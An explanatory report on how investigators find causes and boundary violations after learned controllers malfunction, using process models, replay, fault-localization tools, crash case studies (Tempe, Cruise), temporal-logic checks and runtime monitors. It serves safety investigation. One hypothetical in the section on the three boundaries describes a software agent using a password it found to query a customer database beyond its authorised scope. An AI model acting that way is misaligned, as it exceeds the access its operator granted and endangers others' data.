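# Explaining learned controllers after a malfunction: finding the cause, locating boundary violations and guiding retraining

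## Learned controllers, their operating limits and what an explanation is

A learned controller is a system that chooses its actions by a rule that engineers have fitted to data or to reward, rather than written by hand. Such controllers steer vehicles, move robot arms, run parts of industrial plants and, as software agents, carry out tasks on computers. The rule is usually a neural network, and an engineer can learn very little from its numerical weights about why the system acted as it did. This becomes a practical difficulty after a malfunction, when somebody has to find the cause, work out where the system left the conditions it was meant for, and decide what to change before it runs again. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining a learned controller's decisions, but it is an open question how much those explanations add to an investigator's older tools, such as logs, tests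 and alarms.

### A vehicle that brakes too late

In an invented example, a driverless vehicle carries pallets around a warehouse. Its controller takes in camera images, laser-scanner distances, wheel speed and the weight on the forks, and sends commands to the motor and brake many times a second. Engineers trained it in simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which it received a numerical reward for deliveries and a penalty for collisions. The result was a policy, the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) writes a policy as π(s) = a when it gives one action a for each state s, or as π(a|s) when it gives a probability for each action.

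The vehicle is carrying a 900 kg load at 2 metres per second towards a crossing where a forklift is standing. It brakes fully when 2.3 metres remain and hits the forklift at about 0.7 metres per second. Technicians find nothing broken. The scanner measured the distance correctly and the brakes delivered their rated force of 1,000 newtons. A vehicle of total mass m, moving at speed v under a braking force F, needs a distance of mv²/2F to stop. The vehicle weighs 400 kg empty, so with this load it needed 2.6 metres. No load in the training simulator exceeded 600 kg. With a 600 kg load, the vehicle would have stopped in 2.0 metres, so braking at the same point would have left 30 centimetres between it and the forklift.

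The technicians can use replay, running the recorded inputs through the same software again, either unchanged or with one thing altered. If they lower the recorded weight from 900 to 600 kg and the brake command comes at the same instant, the policy makes no distinction between the two loads. They can also state a counterfactual, a claim about what the controller would have done, or what would have followed, had something been different ("with 600 kg on the forks the vehicle would have stopped in time"). They can compute an attribution, a score for how much each input contributed to an output. The vehicle also has a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs alongside the controller and raises an alarm when some condition fails. This monitor sounds its alarm when an obstacle comes within 1.5 metres of the moving vehicle. In this incident, the brakes were already on by then.

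### The control loop and the process model

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) presents STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. In STAMP, an accident happens when a system fails to enforce the constraints that keep it out of dangerous states, as happened in the warehouse. Most earlier accounts traced an accident back through a chain of events to a broken component or a human error.

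Its basic unit is a loop in which a controller sends commands to a controlled process, here the moving vehicle with its load, and sensors return feedback about the state of that process. Leveson adopts four conditions for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, be able to determine its state, and be or contain a model of it. This process model covers the controlled process and its surroundings. A thermostat needs a model with one or two variables, and air traffic control needs one with many. Leveson argues that any process model must contain the required relations among the variables, their current values, and the ways the process can change state. The warehouse controller had the correct current values, but its model of how speed falls under full braking was wrong for any load above 600 kg.

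*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to the hazard-analysis method built on STAMP, describes the process model as the controller's "internal beliefs". The term is shorthand, since a thermostat has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. The handbook distinguishes the process model from the control algorithm, which uses the model to choose a command. In hand-written software, an engineer can often find the two separately. The Mars Polar Lander was lost because its software mistook noise from the landing-leg sensors for touchdown and shut the engines off 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) separates that accident into an error in the process model (on the ground) and the unsafe command that followed from it (disable the thrusters). In a neural network that goes straight from camera images to brake commands, the process model is implicit in the same weights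 that choose the action, so an investigator has to infer it.

A landing accident at Warsaw in September 1993 shows that a wrong process model can cause harm even when every part works. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so the Airbus A320's software withheld it until signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed showed that the aircraft had landed. At Warsaw, the wheels skimmed over water on the runway. According to Thomas (2018), in slides on the crash, the wheel brakes stayed unavailable for 4 seconds and the reversers for 9, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The software had run as its designers intended, and Airbus afterwards lowered the weight threshold from 6.3 tons to 2, in effect correcting the process model.

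Human operators also have process models, which must cover the automation as well as the machine. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed softly in a crosswind at Moscow in 2012. The switches that sense weight on the wheels did not close, so the software did not register the landing and the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots wrongly expected the reversers to deploy as they always had, and called for high engine power to stop sooner. The engines pushed the aircraft forwards instead, and it ended up against a highway embankment.

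Leveson holds that when sound components interact to cause an accident, the reason is most often a mismatch between process models and the real state of the process. She supports this with cases, though some fit less neatly. At an English chemical plant, the programmers had instructions that if a fault occurred, the computer should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. A low-oil signal arrived just after the computer had added catalyst to a reactor and just as it began to increase the cooling water. The computer held the water at a low rate, as specified, and the reactor overheated. The accident came more from a missing constraint (open the water valve before the catalyst valve) than from an incorrect model of the plant, so an investigator who looks only for a wrong process model can miss the fault.

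It is unsettled whether STAMP works as well for learned systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies its terms to AI systems almost unchanged, while *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists the transfer as an open question and warns that a detailed model of a system can lead people to assume the system is safe because it passed the analysis. The control loop is at least useful here for naming the places where a fault can occur.

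### Three boundaries

The operating envelope is the region in which a system is meant to work. Three different things bound it, and they seldom coincide.

Declared limits are the conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds or tasks, for which somebody has approved the system. For vehicles, these limits are usually called the operational design domain. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives the limits for a proposed flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. The flights would take place between dawn and dusk, in weather fit for visual flying, between a minimum and a maximum altitude, and away from other traffic. For a software agent, the declared limit is its authorised scope, which is the set of files, accounts, tools and machines its operator has allowed it to use.

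Training coverage is the range of situations in the training data or simulator. Its boundary is harder to define. The warehouse simulator stopped at 600 kg, which is a sharp limit in one variable, but training may have included many heavy loads and many sloping floors without ever including a heavy load on a slope. Policies also differ in how far a situation can be from their training examples before they fail, and nobody can determine that distance from the examples alone.

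Safety limits mark the states that the system must never enter, regardless of its documentation or training. Hobbs and colleagues write each limit as a function h(x) of the state x that must stay at or above zero, and call the states that satisfy all the limits the safe set. They also require the functions to exclude states from which the system can no longer avoid a violation. For example, an aircraft may be at a permitted distance from its leader but closing so fast that no command can prevent a collision. For the warehouse vehicle, a suitable function is h = d − mv²/2F, where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. It falls below zero as soon as the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

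A boundary violation is any moment when the system is outside at least one of these boundaries. Suppose the warehouse's owner had approved loads up to 1,000 kg, and the drive from the loading bay to the crossing took four minutes. For nearly all of that time the vehicle was outside its training coverage but inside the other two boundaries, because 900 kg was a permitted load and there was ample room to stop. It crossed the safety limit 2.6 metres from the forklift, about 0.15 seconds before the brake command, so an investigator who checked only distances would date the violation four minutes late. The vehicle never crossed a declared limit, so checking only the approval document would reveal no violation. As a repair, the owner could either retrain the controller on heavier loads or lower the approved load to 600 kg.

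A software agent can show the opposite pattern. Suppose an agent with permission to edit one code repository finds a password and uses it to query the company's customer database. The query is harmless, and the agent may have practised thousands like it in training, but the agent has left its authorised scope.

### Readable rules, later accounts and faithfulness

There are two ways to learn why a controller acted as it did. An interpretable controller has a decision rule that a person can read and follow, such as a decision tree, a set of rules, an equation or a short program. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque controller's decision, produced afterwards by a separate method. Saulières, who surveyed more than 250 papers, uses "explanation" for both and admits that this stretches the word. After a malfunction, a technician who reads the decision tree that was driving a vehicle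 can see the rule that made it brake late. If she has only a post-hoc explanation, it may differ from the rule the controller used.

Surrogate policies can fall into either category. A surrogate is a readable model, often a decision tree, that engineers train to imitate the opaque policy. While the network still drives the vehicle, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and it can match the network in every ordinary aisle but output a different action at the crossing. If the engineers replace the network with the tree, the tree becomes an interpretable controller, and its disagreements with the old network no longer matter for explaining what the vehicle does.

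Faithfulness is the agreement between an explanation and the decision process it describes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing models, distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst kind may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, and give the example of a judge who relies on a program's stated reasons for predicting that a defendant will offend again.

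In the warehouse, an explanation might be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose an attribution method colours the camera image by importance and marks a patch of glare on the floor in front of the forklift. The technicians conclude that glare hid the forklift, which is easy to believe because glare also blinds human drivers. They add glare to the training images, but the vehicle has another collision the next time it carries 900 kg. A faithful explanation would have shown that the moment of braking did not depend on load weight above 600 kg. A replay with the glare edited out could have exposed the mistake, because the brake command would have come just as late.

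That kind of check is close to what *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) asks for, which is a test that could refute the explanation, based on the model's behaviour under intervention and not on how the explanation reads. It also follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, but that degree is hard to measure. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argued that existing tests of models' written explanations look only at outputs, and so measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the field as relying on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Most of this work concerns language models, and although the definition also applies to a controller that brakes or steers, the tests may not.

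### The claim and its rival

This report examines the claim that explaining a learned controller's decisions, in addition to using logs, replay, monitors and tests, improves the work after a malfunction. The claim has three parts, and each could be false even if the others are true.

1. Explanations help locate the cause. Given the same malfunction, investigators who have the explanation should name the faulty element (a sensor, the training data, the reward, the policy, the brakes) more often or sooner than investigators who lack it.
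2. Explanations help identify the boundary violation. Investigators should be better at saying which boundary the system crossed, and when.
3. Explanations help correct the process model. Retraining that follows the explanation should remove the fault more reliably, or with less damage to other behaviour, than retraining on the recorded failures alone.

The first part, finding the cause, is ambiguous because a malfunction can be explained in several ways. Leveson counted seven ways to account for a single wrong entry in the navigation computer of an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, from a hurried pilot to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each was a complete explanation of the events in the formal sense. A fair test therefore has to define in advance what counts as finding the cause, for example by planting a known fault or by requiring a change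 that makes the malfunction disappear.

The rival view is that testing, monitoring and good records suffice, and that explanations of the policy add little beyond a story. Engineers already work this way. In the flight test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, a monitor sits between the neural network and the aircraft. When a command would break a safety limit, the monitor substitutes the nearest command that would not, and it works without an explanation of the network's choice. *F4R* (2026) diagnoses failed robot runs from two cameras' frames. Its program identifies the earliest visible failure, the object and operation involved, and up to three contributing conditions, such as friction or lighting. The results go into a failure record that guides improvements to the robot. In the warehouse, one trial run with 900 kg on the forks would have exposed the fault, and a monitor that computed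 stopping distance from the measured weight would have braked in time.

A defender of the claim will reply that someone had to think of weight first. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the root causes of machine-learning failures can lie in the data, the training process or the network's architecture, and that observing failures in operation does not fully reveal them. That is a reason to look beyond the operating log, but a record of the training loads would also have shown the gap at 600 kg, without an explanation of any decision. The disagreement is about how often investigators can list the conditions worth testing without first learning what the policy responds to.

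## Recording and replaying a malfunction to find the faulty part

With good records, engineers can replay a malfunction, change one thing at a time and look for the change that makes the failure disappear. They can test only conditions that the records let them reconstruct. If the warehouse vehicle had not stored the weight on its forks, nobody could have replayed the collision with a lighter load, even after guessing that weight mattered. The search for a faulty part therefore depends on what the designers chose to store before the malfunction.

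### What the system has to store

| Record | What investigators cannot determine without it |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs, such as camera images and laser scans | Whether the sensors picked up the hazard at all, and what altered software would have done with the same scene |
| Intermediate estimates, such as object labels, speeds and predicted paths | Whether the system misjudged the scene, or judged it correctly and chose badly |
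| Commands to motors and brakes, with the measured response | Whether the controller gave a wrong command or the machine failed to carry out a right one |
| Versions of the software, model, settings and map | Whether a rerun uses the controller that malfunctioned or a different one |
| Random seeds and the timing of internal messages | Whether a failure that does not recur in replay was a matter of chance or depended on something missing from the records |
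| Messages to and from people | Whether an operator received a warning, ignored it, or gave the instruction that led to the event |

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, so reusing the seed reproduces those choices. For a software agent, the recording is a transcript of instructions, tool calls and replies rather than sensor data and motor commands.

Device records settled whether the operator of an Uber test vehicle had been using its tablet just before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, which displayed the route and let her report unusual events. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the tablet's log contained no interaction near the time of the crash.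 Records from a video service showed that her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. A test vehicle can also store much more data than an ordinary one. The car's factory-fitted modules kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, while Uber's system had data on all 39 minutes the car spent on public roads.

Regulators have begun to require such records. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted an international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation 185, covering passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. Vehicles must carry a data storage system for safety-relevant data, according to UN News (2026), which expected the rules to enter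 into force about a month later. CLEPA, the association of European car-part suppliers, instead expected implementation around late 2026 or early 2027 (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026). A proposed amendment on GlobalAutoRegs would require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it.

Other recording duties are more general. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, once the Act's rules for such systems apply. The European aviation agency EASA asks designers, in non-binding guidance on machine learning, to record the data needed to explain a system's behaviour after operation. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously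 store sensor data and relevant internal states. A general duty to log events does not guarantee that the intermediate estimates will be available when someone needs them, and neither does a recorder with a short memory.

### Replacing one signal at a time

Many driving systems consist of modules that pass messages along a chain. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses a path and speed for the vehicle. A control module then turns the plan into steering and braking.

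An error near the start of this chain can pass through many later steps before it causes visible harm. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a review of research on the problem, identifies two further difficulties. Most modules run in every scenario, so a list of the code that ran does little to locate the fault. Failed tests also rarely stop at the faulty point, whereas a crashing program often does.

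Engineers can look for the faulty part by changing the recorded messages between modules. They first replay the event unchanged to check that the failure recurs. Then they replace one module's output with its true value, taken from video or careful measurement of the scene, and rerun everything after it. If the failure disappears, it would not have happened without the error in that output, had everything else stayed the same.

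Suppose the owner of the warehouse has replaced the vehicle's single network with three modules, for perception, prediction and planning. The vehicle is carrying 600 kg at 2 metres per second and needs 2.0 metres to stop. Five metres ahead, a worker pushing a tall trolley is approaching its path from the side at 1 metre per second. Perception measures the trolley's position and speed correctly but labels it a shelf. Prediction treats shelves as stationary, so planning keeps the vehicle at full speed until the trolley enters its lane 1.5 metres ahead. The vehicle then brakes but hits the trolley at 1 metre per second. The engineers make four runs.

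| Signal replaced | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The vehicle hits the trolley at 1 metre per second, as in the recording |
| Trolley's position and speed, replaced with exact measurements | The same collision |
| Trolley's label, changed from "shelf" to "person with trolley" | Prediction gives a crossing path, and the vehicle stops 3 metres short |
| Predicted path, changed from stationary to crossing | The vehicle stops 3 metres short, although the label is still wrong |

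The planner is not at fault, because it braked in time whenever it received the right path. Replacing the planner's own output could not have shown this, since a correct brake command prevents almost any collision, whatever its cause. The wrong label is the earliest error, but the prediction module would also have prevented the accident if it had relied on the measured speed instead of the label. The method finds the signals whose correction would have prevented the accident, but to call one module faulty, the engineers need something more, such as a specification of how the prediction module should handle a moving shelf.

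Replacing one module at a time can mislead the engineers if two modules are at fault and either one is enough to cause the collision. No single replacement will prevent it, so they have to try pairs. The recording can also mislead them, because it stops being valid as soon as the altered software behaves differently. If the vehicle had braked earlier, its cameras would have recorded different images from then on, and the worker might have reacted to the braking. A simulator has to generate those images and reactions, so the result depends on the simulator's assumptions.

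### Programs that search for the cause

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for the cause of a driving accident. It reconstructs the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the vehicles, then looks for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it, without changing the driving software. In one example, a research driving system called LAV stopped suddenly in a roundabout, where another car could easily have hit it from behind. The smallest change that prevented this was removing a red truck ahead. This step identified the truck as the trigger and produced a second run, nearly identical to the first, in which nothing went wrong.

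ROCAS next compares the messages between modules in the two runs, giving each pair of messages a difference score between 0 and 1. Two single values score 0 if they match and 1 otherwise. A message with several fields gets the average of its fields' scores, or 1 if the two messages have different numbers of fields. Some differences are only noise, so the program looks for a sudden jump in each channel's score. It traces these jumps backwards from the control commands, keeping a jump only if it came at most three seconds before the one it is supposed to have caused. The module with the earliest jump becomes the suspect.

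Finally, ROCAS changes the settings within that module to find the smallest change that prevents the accident and keeps the earlier driving much the same. Without the requirement to preserve the earlier driving, a vehicle that never moved would count as a solution. LAV braked whenever a neural network output a braking probability above 0.1, and the red truck had raised that probability to about 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 let the vehicle drive on, but raising its maximum speed made no difference.

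Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, most of them involving Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Earlier research had confirmed the causes. ROCAS found a responsible setting for ten types. In the clearest case, Apollo treated any object slower than 0.99 metres per second as stationary, and Apollo hit a car moving at 0.98. Lowering the limit to 0.50 prevented the collision. The other two types involved missing features, such as a way to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and narrowing the search to one module removed 85.8% of them on average. A search of all the modules found nothing within 12 hours.

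Preventing an accident is weaker evidence of a cause than these figures suggest. In another type of accident, LAV stopped for a traffic light that did not apply to its lane, and ROCAS prevented this by raising the braking threshold from 0.10 to 0.90. A vehicle with that setting would drive on when its network gave an 80% probability that it should brake. Feng and colleagues checked their changes on 200 further cases, where vehicles completed more missions with the altered settings than with the originals. But these cases were small variations on the original runs, so they would be a poor test of whether the vehicle now ignores real red lights. The researchers say that ROCAS can help tune settings but not fix them, and that a person still has to inspect how the software uses them.

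*ACAV* (2024) analyses accident recordings. It identified causal events in 103 of 110 recordings from Apollo. A second test used 1,206 recordings from systems with planted faults. This test is fairer because the researchers know the right answer in advance.

Newer programs tend to analyse the recording instead of rerunning the event. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lines up the outputs of all modules in time and uses formal rules about signals such as speed and distance to find when the violation occurred. AI agents then propose explanations and check them against the trace. They must decide whether an odd signal is the source of the fault, an effect of a problem elsewhere, one module's attempt to compensate for another, or a coincidence. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) avoids reruns altogether, because ROCAS and similar tools need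 a scenario that someone can rebuild in simulation. It can therefore be used for many more incidents, but without a rerun it cannot perform the replacement that would confirm its leading hypothesis.

### Causes outside the operating log

In the roundabout case, ROCAS identified a threshold as the cause because it can change only the software's settings. An engineer might just as reasonably blame the network, which responded to a red truck as if the car needed to brake. The log contains the network's output of 0.2 but not why the network produced it. Feng and colleagues suggest that the truck shared features with a red traffic light. This is plausible, but removing the whole truck does not show which of its features mattered.

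Qi, Dong and colleagues argued that failures in operation do not fully reveal their root causes, and designed a method called DeepSTPA to address this. It extends the hazard analysis of the *STPA Handbook*. The analyst adds the development process to the diagram of the control loop, from data collection to training and deployment, and breaks the network down into its layers. For the red truck, this would lead an engineer to ask whether the training images included red vehicles at the height of traffic lights, and whether anyone had tested if the network confuses the two. The answers would be in the dataset and training records, so a developer who wants to be able to explain failures has to keep those as well. DeepSTPA only lists possible causes, and showing that one of them was responsible takes a further test, such as retraining with more red trucks.

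### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, at a point with no crosswalk. The system had reported no sensor failures and had been tracking her for 5.6 seconds. At the investigators' request, Uber played back the sensor data, and the NTSB compiled a timeline of how the system had classified her and where it had predicted she would go.

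| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
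| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not use the woman's movement to work out that she was crossing. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The system planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds it calculated that steering would no longer avoid her.

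Even then, the software did not brake hard. Uber had been worried about false alarms, so the software suppressed braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. By the time the second ended, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the crash, so it sounded a warning and planned only a gradual slowdown. The Volvo hit the woman at 39 mph.

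The NTSB's figures allow a rough replacement test. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the Volvo was travelling at 44.6 mph (19.9 metres per second) and was about 50 metres from the point of collision. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², and could increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. It would have reached full braking in 1.4 seconds, after 25.6 metres, and stopped 16.2 metres later, for a total of about 42 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes. A correct predicted path at that moment would therefore have prevented the crash, even if the label was still "bicycle". A steady and correct label might also have been enough, because the system could sometimes predict a crossing from the measured velocity of an object it had consistently labelled a pedestrian.

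Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber had changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, and stop suppressing braking. The simulation suggests that the new software would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which change was responsible.

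A second simulation supports the view that a separate safety check can work without an explanation. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

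The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. Video showed that she had looked down for about five seconds and looked up one second before impact. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Finding the software fault could not have settled whether Uber should have relied on one person to catch it.

### San Francisco, October 2023

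On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its lane. The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published a root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, with many passages blacked out. Exponent's investigators interviewed Cruise's engineers and used a program called Webviz to go through the recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. They found no hardware failure or reported software fault that could have contributed.

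The Cruise car had been tracking the woman correctly for more than 35 seconds when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds later. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possible effects of one. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, and Exponent calculated that a brake request after that moment could not have prevented contact. The car began sending brake commands 0.25 seconds before impact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

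The dragging had a different cause. Cruise's software used an object's last tracked position to work out where it had struck the car. Just before impact, the laser scanners used for tracking detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software registered a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for this one it tried to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not accept its position because the map's label for the lane edge was wrong. The car set off again, reached 7.7 mph and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Images that ended seven seconds after the impact would have missed the last 1.8 seconds of movement.

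Exponent ruled out one possible cause with reasoning much like a replacement test. The software had lost and regained the label "pedestrian" several times as the woman fell, but its collision response treated every object as a person unless it was a vehicle or something equally large, so a steady label would have changed nothing. Correcting the location of the impact would have produced an emergency stop, and correcting the map would apparently have let the car stay where it was. Exponent called the wrong location the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, although replacement alone gives little reason to rank them. The readable parts of the analysis do not describe a rerun with either error corrected.

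A law firm's report in the same filing shows that good records can still leave people uninformed. Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event. They did not mention the dragging because they expected the regulators to see it in the video. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The law firm could not establish which video the California Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. Koopman (2024) analyzed the accident as an outsider and had to rely on the published documents, so the blacked-out passages also limited what he could check.

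### When one network does everything

Neither inquiry's published account of the driving software relies on a post-hoc explanation method, although this is less certain for San Francisco because passages are missing. The investigators read logged estimates whose meaning the designers had already defined. These included a "bicycle" label, a predicted path along the left lane and a side impact, all of which the software had used to choose its next action. The logs did not record why a network had produced a particular label. In Tempe, Uber could repair the system without knowing the reason, by keeping each object's history when its label changed.

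Suppose a single network had driven the Volvo, turning camera images directly into steering and braking. The log would contain the images and the late brake command, but no labels or predicted paths. Investigators could not have seen that the system kept losing the pedestrian's history, and they would have had no intermediate signal to replace. They could still have altered the scene, for example by removing the bicycle or moving the woman to a crosswalk, and rerun the network to see whether it braked. Feng and colleagues concede that for such systems ROCAS can identify only the triggering object, not a faulty module or setting.

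*CorrectAD* (2025), which aims to improve planners of this kind, uses an AI model to fill the gap. The model receives video from six viewpoints and the planner's chosen path. It is instructed to simulate the planner's decision-making and attribute the collision to the foreground, the background or the weather. This could help engineers choose new training scenes. But the model receives none of the planner's internal signals, so its explanation may be plausible but have little to do with how the planner chose its path.

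## Finding where the system left its operating envelope

Even when a single network turns images directly into steering and braking, the log usually contains speeds, distances, the time of day and the commands. An investigator can compare these with the declared limits and the safety limits without knowing how the network works. Training coverage is harder to check because its boundary lies in the space of all possible inputs and nobody has written it down.

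### Limits written as formulas

Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. A formula combines comparisons, such as "gap ≥ 10 m", using operators such as "and", "not", "always" and "eventually". Formulas are exact enough for a program to check against a recording, but people often find them hard to read. Engineers can use the notation for both declared limits ("while the controller is on, the load never exceeds 1,000 kg") and safety limits.

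The program can also calculate a robustness score, which measures how far the recording was from the edge of the requirement. For a single comparison, the score is the measured value minus the limit. "Always" takes the lowest score over the period, "eventually" takes the highest, "and" takes the lower of its two parts, and "not" reverses the sign. A negative score means the system broke the requirement.

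Suppose a vehicle must always stay at least 10 metres behind the vehicle ahead. Four readings, one second apart, give gaps of 14, 12, 9.5 and 11 metres. The robustness of the whole recording is

min(14 − 10, 12 − 10, 9.5 − 10, 11 − 10) = min(4, 2, −0.5, 1) = −0.5.

The vehicle came half a metre too close, which first shows in the third reading. It crossed the boundary at some point in the second before that reading.

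If a requirement covers both a gap and a speed, an engineer has to scale the two scores before comparing them, because whether "2 metres" or "1 metre per second" is lower depends on the units. Some limits have no useful measure of distance. For example, a software agent either has permission to open a file or doesn't, so the check can only return yes or no.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) uses yes-or-no formulas to monitor an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. One formula requires a speed between 0 and 5 metres per second whenever the system is on and the aircraft is taxiing. Another allows the heading estimate to exceed 10 degrees for less than two seconds. Such allowances prevent needless alarms but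 delay real ones. If an alarm is raised only after a large heading error has lasted 10 seconds, an investigator has to look 10 seconds before the alarm for the start of the trouble.

### When a violation became unavoidable

A violation may become unavoidable some time before the vehicle's gap falls below its limit. A reachable set can reveal this because it contains every state the system could reach within a given time, using any commands its motors and brakes allow. If every possible sequence of commands leads to a violation, the violation is unavoidable.

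Hobbs and colleagues use a function h(x) for safety limits that turns negative when the system can no longer avoid a violation. They distinguish it from a simpler function, φ(x), which is the margin to the limit and turns negative when the system breaks that limit.

In the example, suppose the vehicle ahead brakes after the first reading, then holds a steady speed from the second reading on. At the second reading, the follower is closing at 4.5 metres per second, and its brakes can reduce that by at most 4 metres per second every second. Even under full braking, the gap will shrink by another 4.5²/(2 × 4) ≈ 2.5 metres.

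| Reading | Gap | Margin now (φ) | Closing speed | Lowest margin under full braking (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 m | 4 m | 0 m/s | 4 m |
| 2 | 12 m | 2 m | 4.5 m/s | −0.5 m |
| 3 | 9.5 m | −0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | −0.5 m |
| 4 | 11 m | 1 m | Gap opening | 1 m |

The violation was unavoidable by the second reading, when the gap was still 2 metres above the limit. The later readings match full braking from that point on. Any mistake by the follower's controller happened in the first second.

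The point of no return depends on which commands the analyst allows and what the analyst assumes about other road users. In the Tempe crash, given the braking limits in Uber's software, the last moment to stop was a little over two seconds before impact. According to the software's calculations, steering remained an option for up to a second longer. For systems with many variables, programs can usually only approximate the reachable set, which contains the states the system could still reach. If the approximation is too large, it may include an escape that the vehicle did not have, and the analyst will date the point of no return too late.

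The monitor that corrects the network's commands in their flight test could reveal an even earlier time, because it limits how fast h can fall as h nears zero. If the log records both the original and the corrected commands, an investigator can find when the monitor first changed a command.

### Mapping the boundary of a taxiing aircraft

Engineers can only write a limit into a monitor if they know where it lies. He, Yu and colleagues mapped the limits of the runway system in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* by running it repeatedly in a flight simulator. Their tool, SYSAI, chose the conditions for each run and recorded the aircraft's greatest distance from the centre line. It fitted a statistical model to the results and concentrated further runs near the suspected border between safe and unsafe conditions, so it needed relatively few runs.

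With a permitted distance of 40 feet, the success rate was relatively high only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The training images came from 9 a.m. Images from earlier in the morning were darker, and after 1 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow lay across the runway. Camera brightness and contrast also mattered, but the boundary between safe and unsafe settings was curved, so a separate limit on each would either exclude safe combinations or admit unsafe ones.

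The researchers also placed a black square on the image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. In most positions it made little difference, but near the horizon or the aircraft's front wheel, even a small square could badly disturb the steering. They used a map of these sensitive regions to build a monitor. An ordinary image-processing program finds the obstruction, a second step compares its position with the sensitive regions and calculates a risk value, and a temporal formula filters out brief obstructions. A simpler monitor that shut the network off for any spot of a certain size would raise many false alarms.

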